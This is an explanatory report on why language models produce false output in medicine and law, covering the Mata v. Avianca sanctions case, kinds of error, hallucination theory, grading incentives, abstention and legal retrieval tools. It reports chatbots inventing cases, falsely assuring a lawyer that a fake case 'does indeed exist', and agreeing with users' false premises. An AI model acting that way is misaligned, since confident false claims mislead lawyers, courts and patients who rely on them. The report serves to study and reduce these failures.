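# Remedies for Reliability Failures of Language Models in Medicine and Law

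## What goes wrong, and where a remedy can act

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Patients ask these chatbots about symptoms and medicines, while doctors and lawyers use them to look things up, summarize records and draft documents. Most of the output is usable, but some contains invented facts, real sources cited for claims they do not contain, or guesses presented as established fact. These errors can injure a patient or mislead a court.

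Language models are widely used in medicine and law. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that volunteers in the United States shared with researchers between July 2025 and June 2026. About one in ten was mainly about health and medicine, more than any other subject. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 66% of American physicians using language models. In law, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that a public database listed 2,334 court cases with AI-invented material by late November 2026.

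Developers, hospitals, law firms, courts and regulators have proposed remedies. Some are meant to reduce the model's errors, and others are meant to catch errors, keep people from acting on them, or settle who pays afterward.

### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a question, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the first token of the answer. The program picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

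P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

These probabilities come from training. Developers first use a very large body of text to adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. They then train it on example conversations and ratings of its answers so that it responds to requests instead of just continuing text. Many current products also search the web or generate intermediate reasoning before answering, but they still generate the answer token by token.

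The formula has no term for whether the answer is true. True statements still tend to be more probable than false ones, because the training text contains so many of them. But a model learns the form of a statement more easily than the facts in it. An American case citation consists of party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model trained on many citations can produce a well-formed one whether or not the case exists. Models are most likely to get facts wrong when those facts appear only rarely in the training text, for statistical reasons that are also relevant to how developers grade their models.

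Readers normally take clumsy or hesitant prose as a warning that an answer may be wrong. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) point out that current models are fluent by default, so fluency no longer separates good answers from bad ones, and a confident wrong answer gives the reader no cue to check it. They propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors, though other writers use it more broadly. In an exercise reported in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), researchers had models write a judgment for the qualifying exam of Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examiners praised the style and language but gave every model zero points for its use of legal provisions.

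### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known failure of this kind happened in a personal injury suit in federal court in New York. Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed it almost day by day in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

Roberto Mata alleged that a metal serving cart struck his knee on an Avianca flight. In January 2023 the airline asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had always practiced in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave only limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT and took it for "a super search engine". He first asked it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant", meaning that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. He then asked for supporting case law, specific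 holdings and more cases. ChatGPT produced names, citations and excerpts of decisions that did not exist.

Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and filed it on March 1. LoDuca had reviewed it for style but had not read any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support the points at issue. The court also searched for the cases, then ordered LoDuca to produce them. On April 25 he filed supposed copies or excerpts, which also came from ChatGPT. Castel called the legal analysis in one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, "gibberish". The case begins as a wrongful death claim, then becomes a claim by a man who could not board an overbooked flight.

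Schwartz had searched for the full text of *Varghese* but could not find it. At some point he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real. The reply was that the case "does indeed exist" and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. His accounts of when and why he asked kept changing, which counted against him.

The lawyers admitted the truth only on May 25. Castel found that both had acted in bad faith. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm jointly, and made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He also noted that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth in March or April. The court also dismissed Mata's suit, according to the legal news site Above the Law. The invented cases may not be why he lost, since Avianca was already arguing that he had missed the deadline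 to sue when his lawyers first used ChatGPT.

### Six kinds of failure

Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, the source for the count of court cases, lists ten fabricated decisions, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation for *Mata*. A check that catches one of these kinds of error can miss another.

*Fabrication* is output that asserts something that does not exist or did not happen. *Varghese* is a legal example. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) cites a medical one, in which GPT-3, an early model, responded to incomplete clinical prompts with fluent, invented prescriptions.

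In a *misrepresented source*, the document is real but does not say what the text claims. The fake *Varghese* opinion, for example, cites *In re Rimstat* when discussing a bankruptcy rule. *Rimstat* is a real appeals decision, but it concerns penalties for lawyers' misconduct and does not discuss that rule. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues) describes a medical counterpart, a clinical note with symptoms or history that do not match the patient's original record. Such errors are harder to catch than invented documents. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns lawyers that a real case cited for the wrong point will pass a database search and perhaps a quick skim. These errors may also be becoming more common. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's observation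 from February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.

An *omission* leaves out something that a competent answer would contain. In medicine, the missing item can be a diagnostic test, a drug or a referral to more urgent care (*IatroBench*, 2026). In law, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports on a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes left out good arguments from earlier filings. Checking a text sentence by sentence doesn't reveal omissions, because every sentence in it may be true. When Wu and colleagues tested medical advice from current models in 2026, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

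*Misplaced confidence* means that an answer is stated with more confidence than its reliability warrants. ChatGPT's assurance that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" is a clear example. In medicine, a model may present one plausible diagnosis as certain without going through the alternatives. Answers should be calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Of the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% should be correct.

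*Agreement with a user's false premise*, which researchers call sycophancy, also occurred in *Mata*, where the first prompt already contained the conclusion. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) measured it with 51 questions that each contained a false assumption about Islamic law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, accepted fewer than 8% of the assumptions, GPT-5 and Grok-4 between 18% and 25%, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B 86%. This wide spread suggests that developers can do a good deal about the failure. In a less obvious form of it, models in the simulated consultations of *DLawBench* (2026) accepted a client's unverified story and built legal support for it, so their legal work could look competent even though they had not examined the facts. In medicine, the equivalent failure is complying with a dangerous or illogical request, and *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) cites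 studies in which medical models did so.

The last kind is *inconsistency between runs*. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) documents models that give different answers when the same legal question is repeated word for word. One possible reason is that models choose randomly among likely tokens. Another is that different servers round numbers slightly differently or do calculations in a different order. A related problem appears in medicine. When Wu and colleagues had physicians change case details that should not have affected the advice, every model's performance fell.

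Kim, Gal and colleagues propose using a model's inconsistency to diagnose a wrong answer by rephrasing the question about ten times. If any phrasing produces the right answer, the model has the information but applies it unreliably, and simple changes to the prompt or settings may help. If none does, and the answers stay confident, the information is probably missing or inaccessible, and fixing the problem will likely require outside documents or retraining.

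### What makes a use high-stakes

An error that is trivial in a student's notes can be serious in a prescription. Wu and colleagues built a test from 100 real consultations between physicians and specialists, and had specialists rate possible actions on a scale that includes the World Health Organization's grades of harm. Following a model's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing could have caused it in 37%, so withholding advice also carries risk. These figures measure potential harm on a test, not injuries to patients.

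Errors also differ in whether they can be reversed. A lawyer can withdraw a brief, but nobody can take back a dose that a patient has swallowed. Legal errors can still leave a lasting record. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the legal database Lexis has begun to attach a notice to court decisions that mention unverifiable citations, without changing the text of those decisions.

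Whether an error is caught also depends on who is in a position to notice it. In *Mata*, a skilled opponent had a strong incentive to look up the citations. A patient using a chatbot alone has no opponent to check its answers and usually no medical training. Kim, Jeong and colleagues observe that non-experts may struggle to spot errors that specialists would recognize. A self-represented litigant, someone who goes to court without a lawyer, does have an opponent, but often learns of the error only when that opponent or the judge points it out.

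### The chain from training to harm

Between a model's training and an injury lie several steps, and a remedy can act at any of them.

| Link | What happened in *Mata* | Remedies that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Training | ChatGPT acquired the form of case law without a reliable link to real cases | Changes to training and grading |
| Answer | Requests for supporting cases produced invented ones | Retrieval of documents; confidence estimates and abstention |
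| Checking | LoDuca read no cited case; Schwartz could not find *Varghese* and kept silent | Automatic checking; human review; court rules on verification |
| Reliance | The lawyers filed the brief and stood by it | Protection of lay users; approval of medical devices before sale |
| Harm | The opponent and the court lost time; real judges' names appeared on fake opinions | Sanctions; liability; monitoring of devices after sale |

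The placement is approximate because several remedies act on more than one link. A fine comes after the harm, but it is meant to make the next lawyer check. Liability may give a developer a reason to change how it trains its models, and a regulator who refuses to approve a product prevents reliance on it.

Even within one link, which remedy works depends on the kind of failure. In Hicks's breakdown for legal work, a lookup tool is enough to detect a case that does not exist. Checking whether a real case supports the point takes careful reading. A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a decision, shows whether that decision is still good law. Spotting a damaging concession or a dropped argument takes a lawyer who knows the client.

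Technical surveys often cover only the early part of the chain. Lamba and colleagues, for example, sort research into cause, detection, mitigation and prevention, across the stages of data, training and text generation. That suits engineering models, but it leaves out what people did once they had the text, which is most of what Castel wrote about.

### Root causes and symptoms

Safety engineers investigate an accident by working backward from the harm and asking at each step which condition allowed it. A *root cause* is a condition whose removal would prevent a whole class of errors. A *symptom* is the visible result of such a condition, such as a false citation in a legal brief. A remedy for symptoms catches errors or reduces their harm after they arise. It can still be well worth having, even though it leaves the root cause in place.

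The failure in *Mata* had at least four causes. ChatGPT generated cases on request, the firm lacked proper access to federal case law, Schwartz believed that the program could not invent a case, and LoDuca signed without reading. Removing any one of these causes would probably have changed the March 1 brief, but the effects beyond that brief would have differed greatly. Better database access would have helped only this firm. If LoDuca had looked up a single citation, he could have stopped this filing, but ChatGPT would have kept inventing cases for everyone else.

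Which condition counts as the root cause therefore depends on which errors one wants to prevent. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool; he faulted the lawyers for abandoning their duty to check what they file. The missing check is a root cause if the aim is to keep unverified filings out of court, but if it is to stop false answers altogether, including those that reach patients unchecked, the cause lies earlier. Part of the dispute over remedies comes from people having different aims.

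## Training and grading models to admit uncertainty

Developers can first act against false answers during training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025), by three OpenAI researchers and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, traces confident falsehoods to two sources. The first stage of training produces some errors for statistical reasons, even if the training text contains none. Later training and testing reward guessing more than admitting ignorance, so the errors survive. The paper's influential proposal is to change how the standard tests of language models award points.

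In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

### From generating statements to classifying them

The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model that imitates its training text. Even a base model trained only on true statements can still generate false ones. To show why, Kalai and colleagues compare generation with a seemingly easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid, of deciding whether a plausible statement is valid or an error.

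Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task. One takes the probability that the model gives to a statement and accepts the statement if that probability is above a fixed threshold. If the classifier makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many errors:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that the base model generates an error.
- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
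- err_iiv is the share of mistakes that the classifier makes on a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are random picks from E. The threshold for accepting a statement is a probability of 1/|E|.
- δ compares the model with its training text. It is the difference between the total probabilities that the two give to statements above the threshold.

The bound follows from the classifier's two kinds of error. When it accepts false statements, each has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the share of E that the classifier accepts cannot exceed the probability that the model generates one of them. When it rejects valid statements, some of the training text's probability lies below the threshold, and the model's total probability below the threshold must match it to within δ. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, because each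 has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest belongs to false statements. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of error concerns only half of the test.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model might give each of 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are false. Each date's probability, 1/365, is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all and is wrong on half of the test. If δ is zero, the bound on the model's error rate is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

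The bound only matters if δ is small, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. If δ were large, training could improve the model's score by scaling some probabilities up or down. In OpenAI's measurements, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the developer rewards the model for good answers. δ is a narrower measure than calibration in the everyday sense, since it covers only one threshold and does not involve any confidence the model states to a user.

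The bound predicts few errors where a classifier can easily tell valid outputs from invalid ones. This fits the fact that models seldom misspell words. Kalai and colleagues also list causes of error other than missing knowledge, including models poorly suited to a task, problems too hard for any computer, unusual prompts and mistakes in the training text.

In this theory, a statement can be valid without being true. *Innovation* (2026) makes this point about an earlier version of the framework, in which a fact is any statement the source documents can contain. By that definition, advice to use a treatment that doctors have since abandoned would still count as a fact if the documents contained it. The theory is therefore better at explaining why models invent cases than why they give outdated advice.

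### Facts that appear only once

The bound becomes more concrete for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. Birthdays are one example. Volume and page numbers in legal citations are nearly as arbitrary, since a model cannot infer from the parties' names where a publisher printed the decision.

Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%,

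err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here E_c is the set of wrong answers to a question c, and min|E_c| is the size of the smallest such set. With a billion examples, the term containing N is about 0.005. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The number of facts the model has seen only once is an estimate of how many it has never seen. The bound does not imply that the model fails to learn the facts it has seen once. Alan Turing devised this estimate, which also works for animals. If many species turn up only once in a sample, the sample probably missed many more. The bound is also close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe a method that keeps δ at zero with an error rate barely above sr.

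### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it helpful and accurate. This stage could in principle teach it to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmark tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model that is unsure can only gain by guessing.

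Suppose that two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 30. The second guesses and gets 6 of them right, so it scores 76 against 70 and ranks higher, despite giving 24 false answers. A law firm or hospital would probably still prefer the first.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10 and can give partial credit, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. They conclude that adding more specialized hallucination tests will not help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Georgia Tech has announced a later version for the journal *Nature*, titled *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

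This is a mathematical argument about incentives. Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The work does not measure how much of the error rate in real products comes from grading, or how far the rate would fall if grading changed.

### A scoring rule with a penalty

The proposed rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer. The number t is a confidence target, and the instructions for each question state it. A model that is right with probability p can expect this score if it answers:

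p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model's confidence, p, is greater than the target, t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 for answering and 0 for abstaining, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary grading, the same guess has an expected score of 0.6.

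| Target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Some Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues build on this practice by proposing that the instructions state the target, because otherwise no model can be best for every possible penalty. They also want the scoring rule in the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Evaluators could then run the same questions at several targets and check whether a model abstains more as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration, and it does not require the model to state a percentage.

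The rule fits citations better than it fits medical advice. A lawyer who gets no answer can look elsewhere, so a score of zero for abstaining is reasonable. In medicine, however, silence can cause harm, and omissions made up most of the severe errors in the test by Wu and colleagues. A rule that doesn't penalize abstaining would not reduce these omissions and might add to them. If a wrong answer lost 3 points and an abstention lost 1 instead of 0, the confidence needed to answer would fall from 75% to 50%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" don't account for how serious an error is. They regard penalties matched to real harm as ideal but impractical, since the harm depends on the question, the use and the user.

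### What the inevitability proofs show

Several papers prove that language models must produce false output, but all the proofs rest on conditions that a real product does not have to meet. They therefore do not rule out removing errors through better training and grading.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define a hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the correct answer given by a function that a computer could calculate. They prove that no model can learn every such function, so any model used as a general problem solver must hallucinate on some questions. The standard way to prove this kind of result is to number all possible models, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model then gets at least one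 question wrong.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) contains a stronger theorem, that there is a single set of acceptable answers for which every model errs on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design or training data. But these errors can still be rare. For example, a model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but most users would never notice.

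The statistical proofs also assume that the model is calibrated. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derived an earlier bound from facts that appear only once in the training data, for calibrated models without prompts or abstentions. The newer bound depends on calibration through the term δ. A developer can avoid these bounds by training the model to do something other than faithfully imitate its training text. Kalai and colleagues give the deliberately trivial example of a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which never hallucinates because it outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

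*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a third result, a 2024 theorem by Bastounis and colleagues. It concerns systems that always answer and that reason consistently, which roughly means treating different wordings of the same problem alike. Such a system will hallucinate infinitely often on certain classes of problems, and even basic arithmetic contains such a class. Avoiding this requires some procedure for recognizing when to give up. The theorem does not establish that current abstention methods amount to such a procedure.

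OpenAI's public reply, *Why language models hallucinate*, accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but denies that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This is correct, but a system that abstains on everything also makes no false statements. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) restates the remaining difficulty as a trade-off between avoiding errors and guaranteeing answers to a wide range of questions. The proofs therefore rule out a model that answers everything correctly, but they do not set a minimum rate of fabricated citations for a legal research tool. Experiments must determine how much such a tool can still answer once it stops guessing.

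### Rewarding calibration during training

Training also uses right-or-wrong grading. Developers usually train reasoning models, which generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so declining to answer earns no more than a wild guess.

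Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters have long used. A correct answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

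Damani and colleagues prove that a model cannot gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of p, and it then equals p². Since p² grows with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of being right. A reward based on the logarithmic score, another common measure of calibration, lacks this property. Under it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.19 at best, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence receives 0.

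They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly after ordinary training and 62.1% after training with the new reward. The average gap between its stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward.

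The improvement partly carried over to other subjects. On six sets of questions unlike those in training, the gap was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward. A gap of 0.21 means stated confidence is still off by about 21 percentage points on average, and none of the six sets consisted of clinical or legal work. The model still gives an answer every time, so its stated confidence only protects someone if the product or the user acts on it. Setting thresholds for that is a separate problem, as is estimating confidence for already trained models.

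### How reasoning training can make abstention worse

Some questions have no good answer because the user has left something out. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. A reliable model would ask for the weight or explain what is missing.

Kirichenko and colleagues, mostly at Meta, combined 20 question sets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable items, including questions with false premises, missing details and unknown answers. They tested 20 models and counted caveats and requests for clarification as abstentions. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost nonexistent on MediQ, a set of medical questions.

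To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, the main subjects of reasoning training, although accuracy on answerable questions rose. In some cases the model made up the missing information. When the researchers let one of the models reason for longer, its accuracy improved further, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse.

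They also tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a version after each stage of training. Training on example conversations and on human preferences increased abstention for most kinds of question. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers then reduced it. For questions with missing details, abstention began to fall earlier, during training on examples, perhaps because the examples included few such questions. Adding more of them would be an easy remedy to try.

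The reasoning text often expressed doubt, but the final answer was definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports something similar: reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but do not abstain when it isn't. Both findings support the argument about incentives, since they suggest that models have at least some of the relevant information and that training discourages them from expressing it. The evidence is limited because the models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, and another model did the scoring, agreeing with human judgments 88% of the time.

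Instructions can help without retraining. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a general instruction describing when not to answer, both kinds of model abstained more often, with little increase in needless abstentions. They doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness. Lawyers should not rely on such instructions. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a legal study in which researchers told models to stop if an argument had no factual basis, and most produced arguments anyway.

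### Error rates across model generations

If training alone were solving the problem, newer models should fabricate fewer citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested this. From court filings that had drawn attention for fabricated citations, they reconstructed 92 prompts that could have led to them. They gave these prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, each the default for free users in its time. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions, and in Westlaw.

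GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 fabricated 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, fabricated 6.57%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001). If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would contain at least one fabrication about 12% of the time at the GPT-4o rate and about half the time at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models also put more citations into each document.

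Liu and colleagues counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its volume and page. They did not count misrepresented sources, so the total error rate is higher. But they built their prompts from known failures, which may make the fabrication rates higher than in everyday use. The test covers only one company's models, and products that search a legal database before answering could do much better or fail in other ways.

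It also does not show why the rate rose again. Reasoning training is one possible cause, but the models differ in many other ways. The rarity of the cited cases does not explain the increase by itself. GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmark decisions, with a median of more than 500 citations by other courts. GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases, with a median as low as 105 citations, yet had the lowest fabrication rate.

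Demir tested six text-generating models, most of them released in 2026, on a modified version of CaseHOLD. In CaseHOLD, a model reads an excerpt from an American court opinion and must pick the holding, or legal ruling, for which the opinion cites a case. Demir added the option "none of these" to all 5,314 test items, and in 1,670 of them he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. The models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the items that had no correct one, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash doing best and GPT-4o-mini, an older model, doing worst. In one item about remedies, all six chose the same wrong holding.

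These percentages are not comparable with the Princeton ones because Demir's models chose from a list designed to mislead them, while ChatGPT wrote whole documents. He also used inexpensive models at low reasoning settings, so his results do not show how the strongest models of 2026 would perform. They do show that a model can fail to abstain even when it has an explicit option to do so.

Demir compared these models with four decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of options and write no text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the altered items. But there was a trade-off between errors and coverage, as Jev also rejected the correct holding in 26% of the items that had one, while the text-generating models did so in fewer than 8%.

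He also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to reproduce Jev's probabilities on 10,000 items from CaseHOLD's separate training set. It learned to answer and abstain much as Jev does and became well calibrated. The training took about 90 minutes on one graphics card and used no answer key. Training a model to abstain can therefore take little compute when the task is narrow and the options are fixed. It is an open question whether a model trained this way would also abstain appropriately when drafting a brief.

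### Whether the grading reform has taken hold

The scoring rule does not appear to have become standard. In September 2026, a year after the proposal, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* still described a "missing benchmark gradient" for abstention, meaning that benchmark scores gave developers no incentive to build models that abstain. Similarly, Demir notes that almost all legal test sets with checkable answers include the correct answer among the options and count every error the same.

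Models trained to abstain when unsure would score lower on today's benchmarks than competitors that guess, which discourages developers from training them that way. The reform works best if the most influential rankings adopt it together, which is why Kalai and colleagues call the problem "socio-technical". Laboratories disclose little about the rewards they use in training, so some may already reward admitting uncertainty more than the public benchmarks do.

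Rewards for calibration have been adopted faster in decision models. TypeSafe trains its model Jev to give probabilities that match actual outcomes. Demir reports that a community index lists more than 170 decision models from many developers, but he also cites a finding that Jev's confidence can stay high when the input contains nothing relevant to the answer.

Hospitals and law firms can penalize wrong answers when they compare products on their own questions, without waiting for the benchmarks. To do this, they must decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Demir tried counting a wrong citation as 1, 5 and 10 times as bad as an unnecessary check by a person, but he knows of no study that has measured the real ratio for legal research.

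## Tying answers to retrieved documents

Developers can also give a model documents to answer from, so that it relies less on what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a program searches a collection for material relevant to the user's question and adds it to the prompt, the text that the model responds to. Makers of legal research tools have claimed that RAG nearly eliminates hallucination. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) quotes an executive of Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, as saying in 2024 that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

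### From question to cited answer

Suppose a lawyer asks in which year a court decided an obscure case. A model working from memory may generate a plausible but wrong year. With retrieval, the program first finds the record of the case and adds it to the prompt, so the model only has to copy the year. The model now calculates P(answer | question, passages) instead of P(answer | question), which makes the correct year much more probable.

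A typical system works in five steps:

1. It turns the question into a search query. Often this is an embedding, a long list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. It compares the query with the passages in its collection.
3. It ranks the passages and keeps the best few.
4. It places them in the prompt together with the question.
5. The model writes an answer and cites the passages.

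For embeddings, a common measure of similarity is

similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

where q is the list of numbers for the query and d the list for a passage. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. Nothing in the formula depends on which state's law a passage describes, how old it is, or whether a later court overruled it. Developers have to add such information separately, for example with filters.

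### How each step fails

Writing a good search query can itself require legal analysis. Magesh and colleagues gave Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool, a bar exam question about an airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful death suit after a plane crash. The question was about negligence, which the tool apparently did not identify before searching. It retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

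The right document may also be missing from the collection. Ask Practical Law AI searches only practice guides written by the company's own lawyers, not court decisions or statutes. It gave incomplete answers to 62% of the researchers' questions. A collection can also contain documents that should not be there. Judge Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his sanctions order in *Mata*. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis then both added the opinion's full text to their databases, with links to other fake cases. They removed the text within a few days.

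Even if the collection contains the right document, the search may not find it. The Lexis+ AI tool relied on a source defining the unrelated term "moral turpitude" when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal law. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) cites a test of legal passage retrieval in which the best models found only 59% of the relevant passages. When the search fails, a cautious model would report that it has no suitable source, but the text-generating models that Demir tested often picked a wrong holding.

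In law, a passage can be relevant and authentic but no longer valid. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a different decision that describes *Casey* and that no court had overturned, so checking the cited decision's status would not have revealed the error. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and leaves out cases that Westlaw marks as bad law. If so, readers can't see the sources of the claims most likely to be wrong.

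The model can also misread a good passage. The Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States* that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has not thereby got back any part of the loan money, but Westlaw's tool reported the opposite. In another answer, the tool presented a defendant's announcement about intellectual property in the online game Second Life as a ruling by the court. Magesh and colleagues warn that where an exception applies, the model may follow the general rule instead of the retrieved passage because the rule appeared so often in training.

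Finally, a citation may be real but not support the claim. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case that another judge had decided.

### The Stanford test of commercial tools

These examples come from the first preregistered test of such tools, by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale. They filed their questions publicly before running them, so they could not later select the ones that made the tools look bad. They put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and, for comparison, to GPT-4 without retrieval. Of the questions, 80 concerned general legal research, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion.

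An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that did not apply or did not support a key claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. This definition explains part of the dispute with the vendors. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which may be accurate if it only means that the links lead to real documents.

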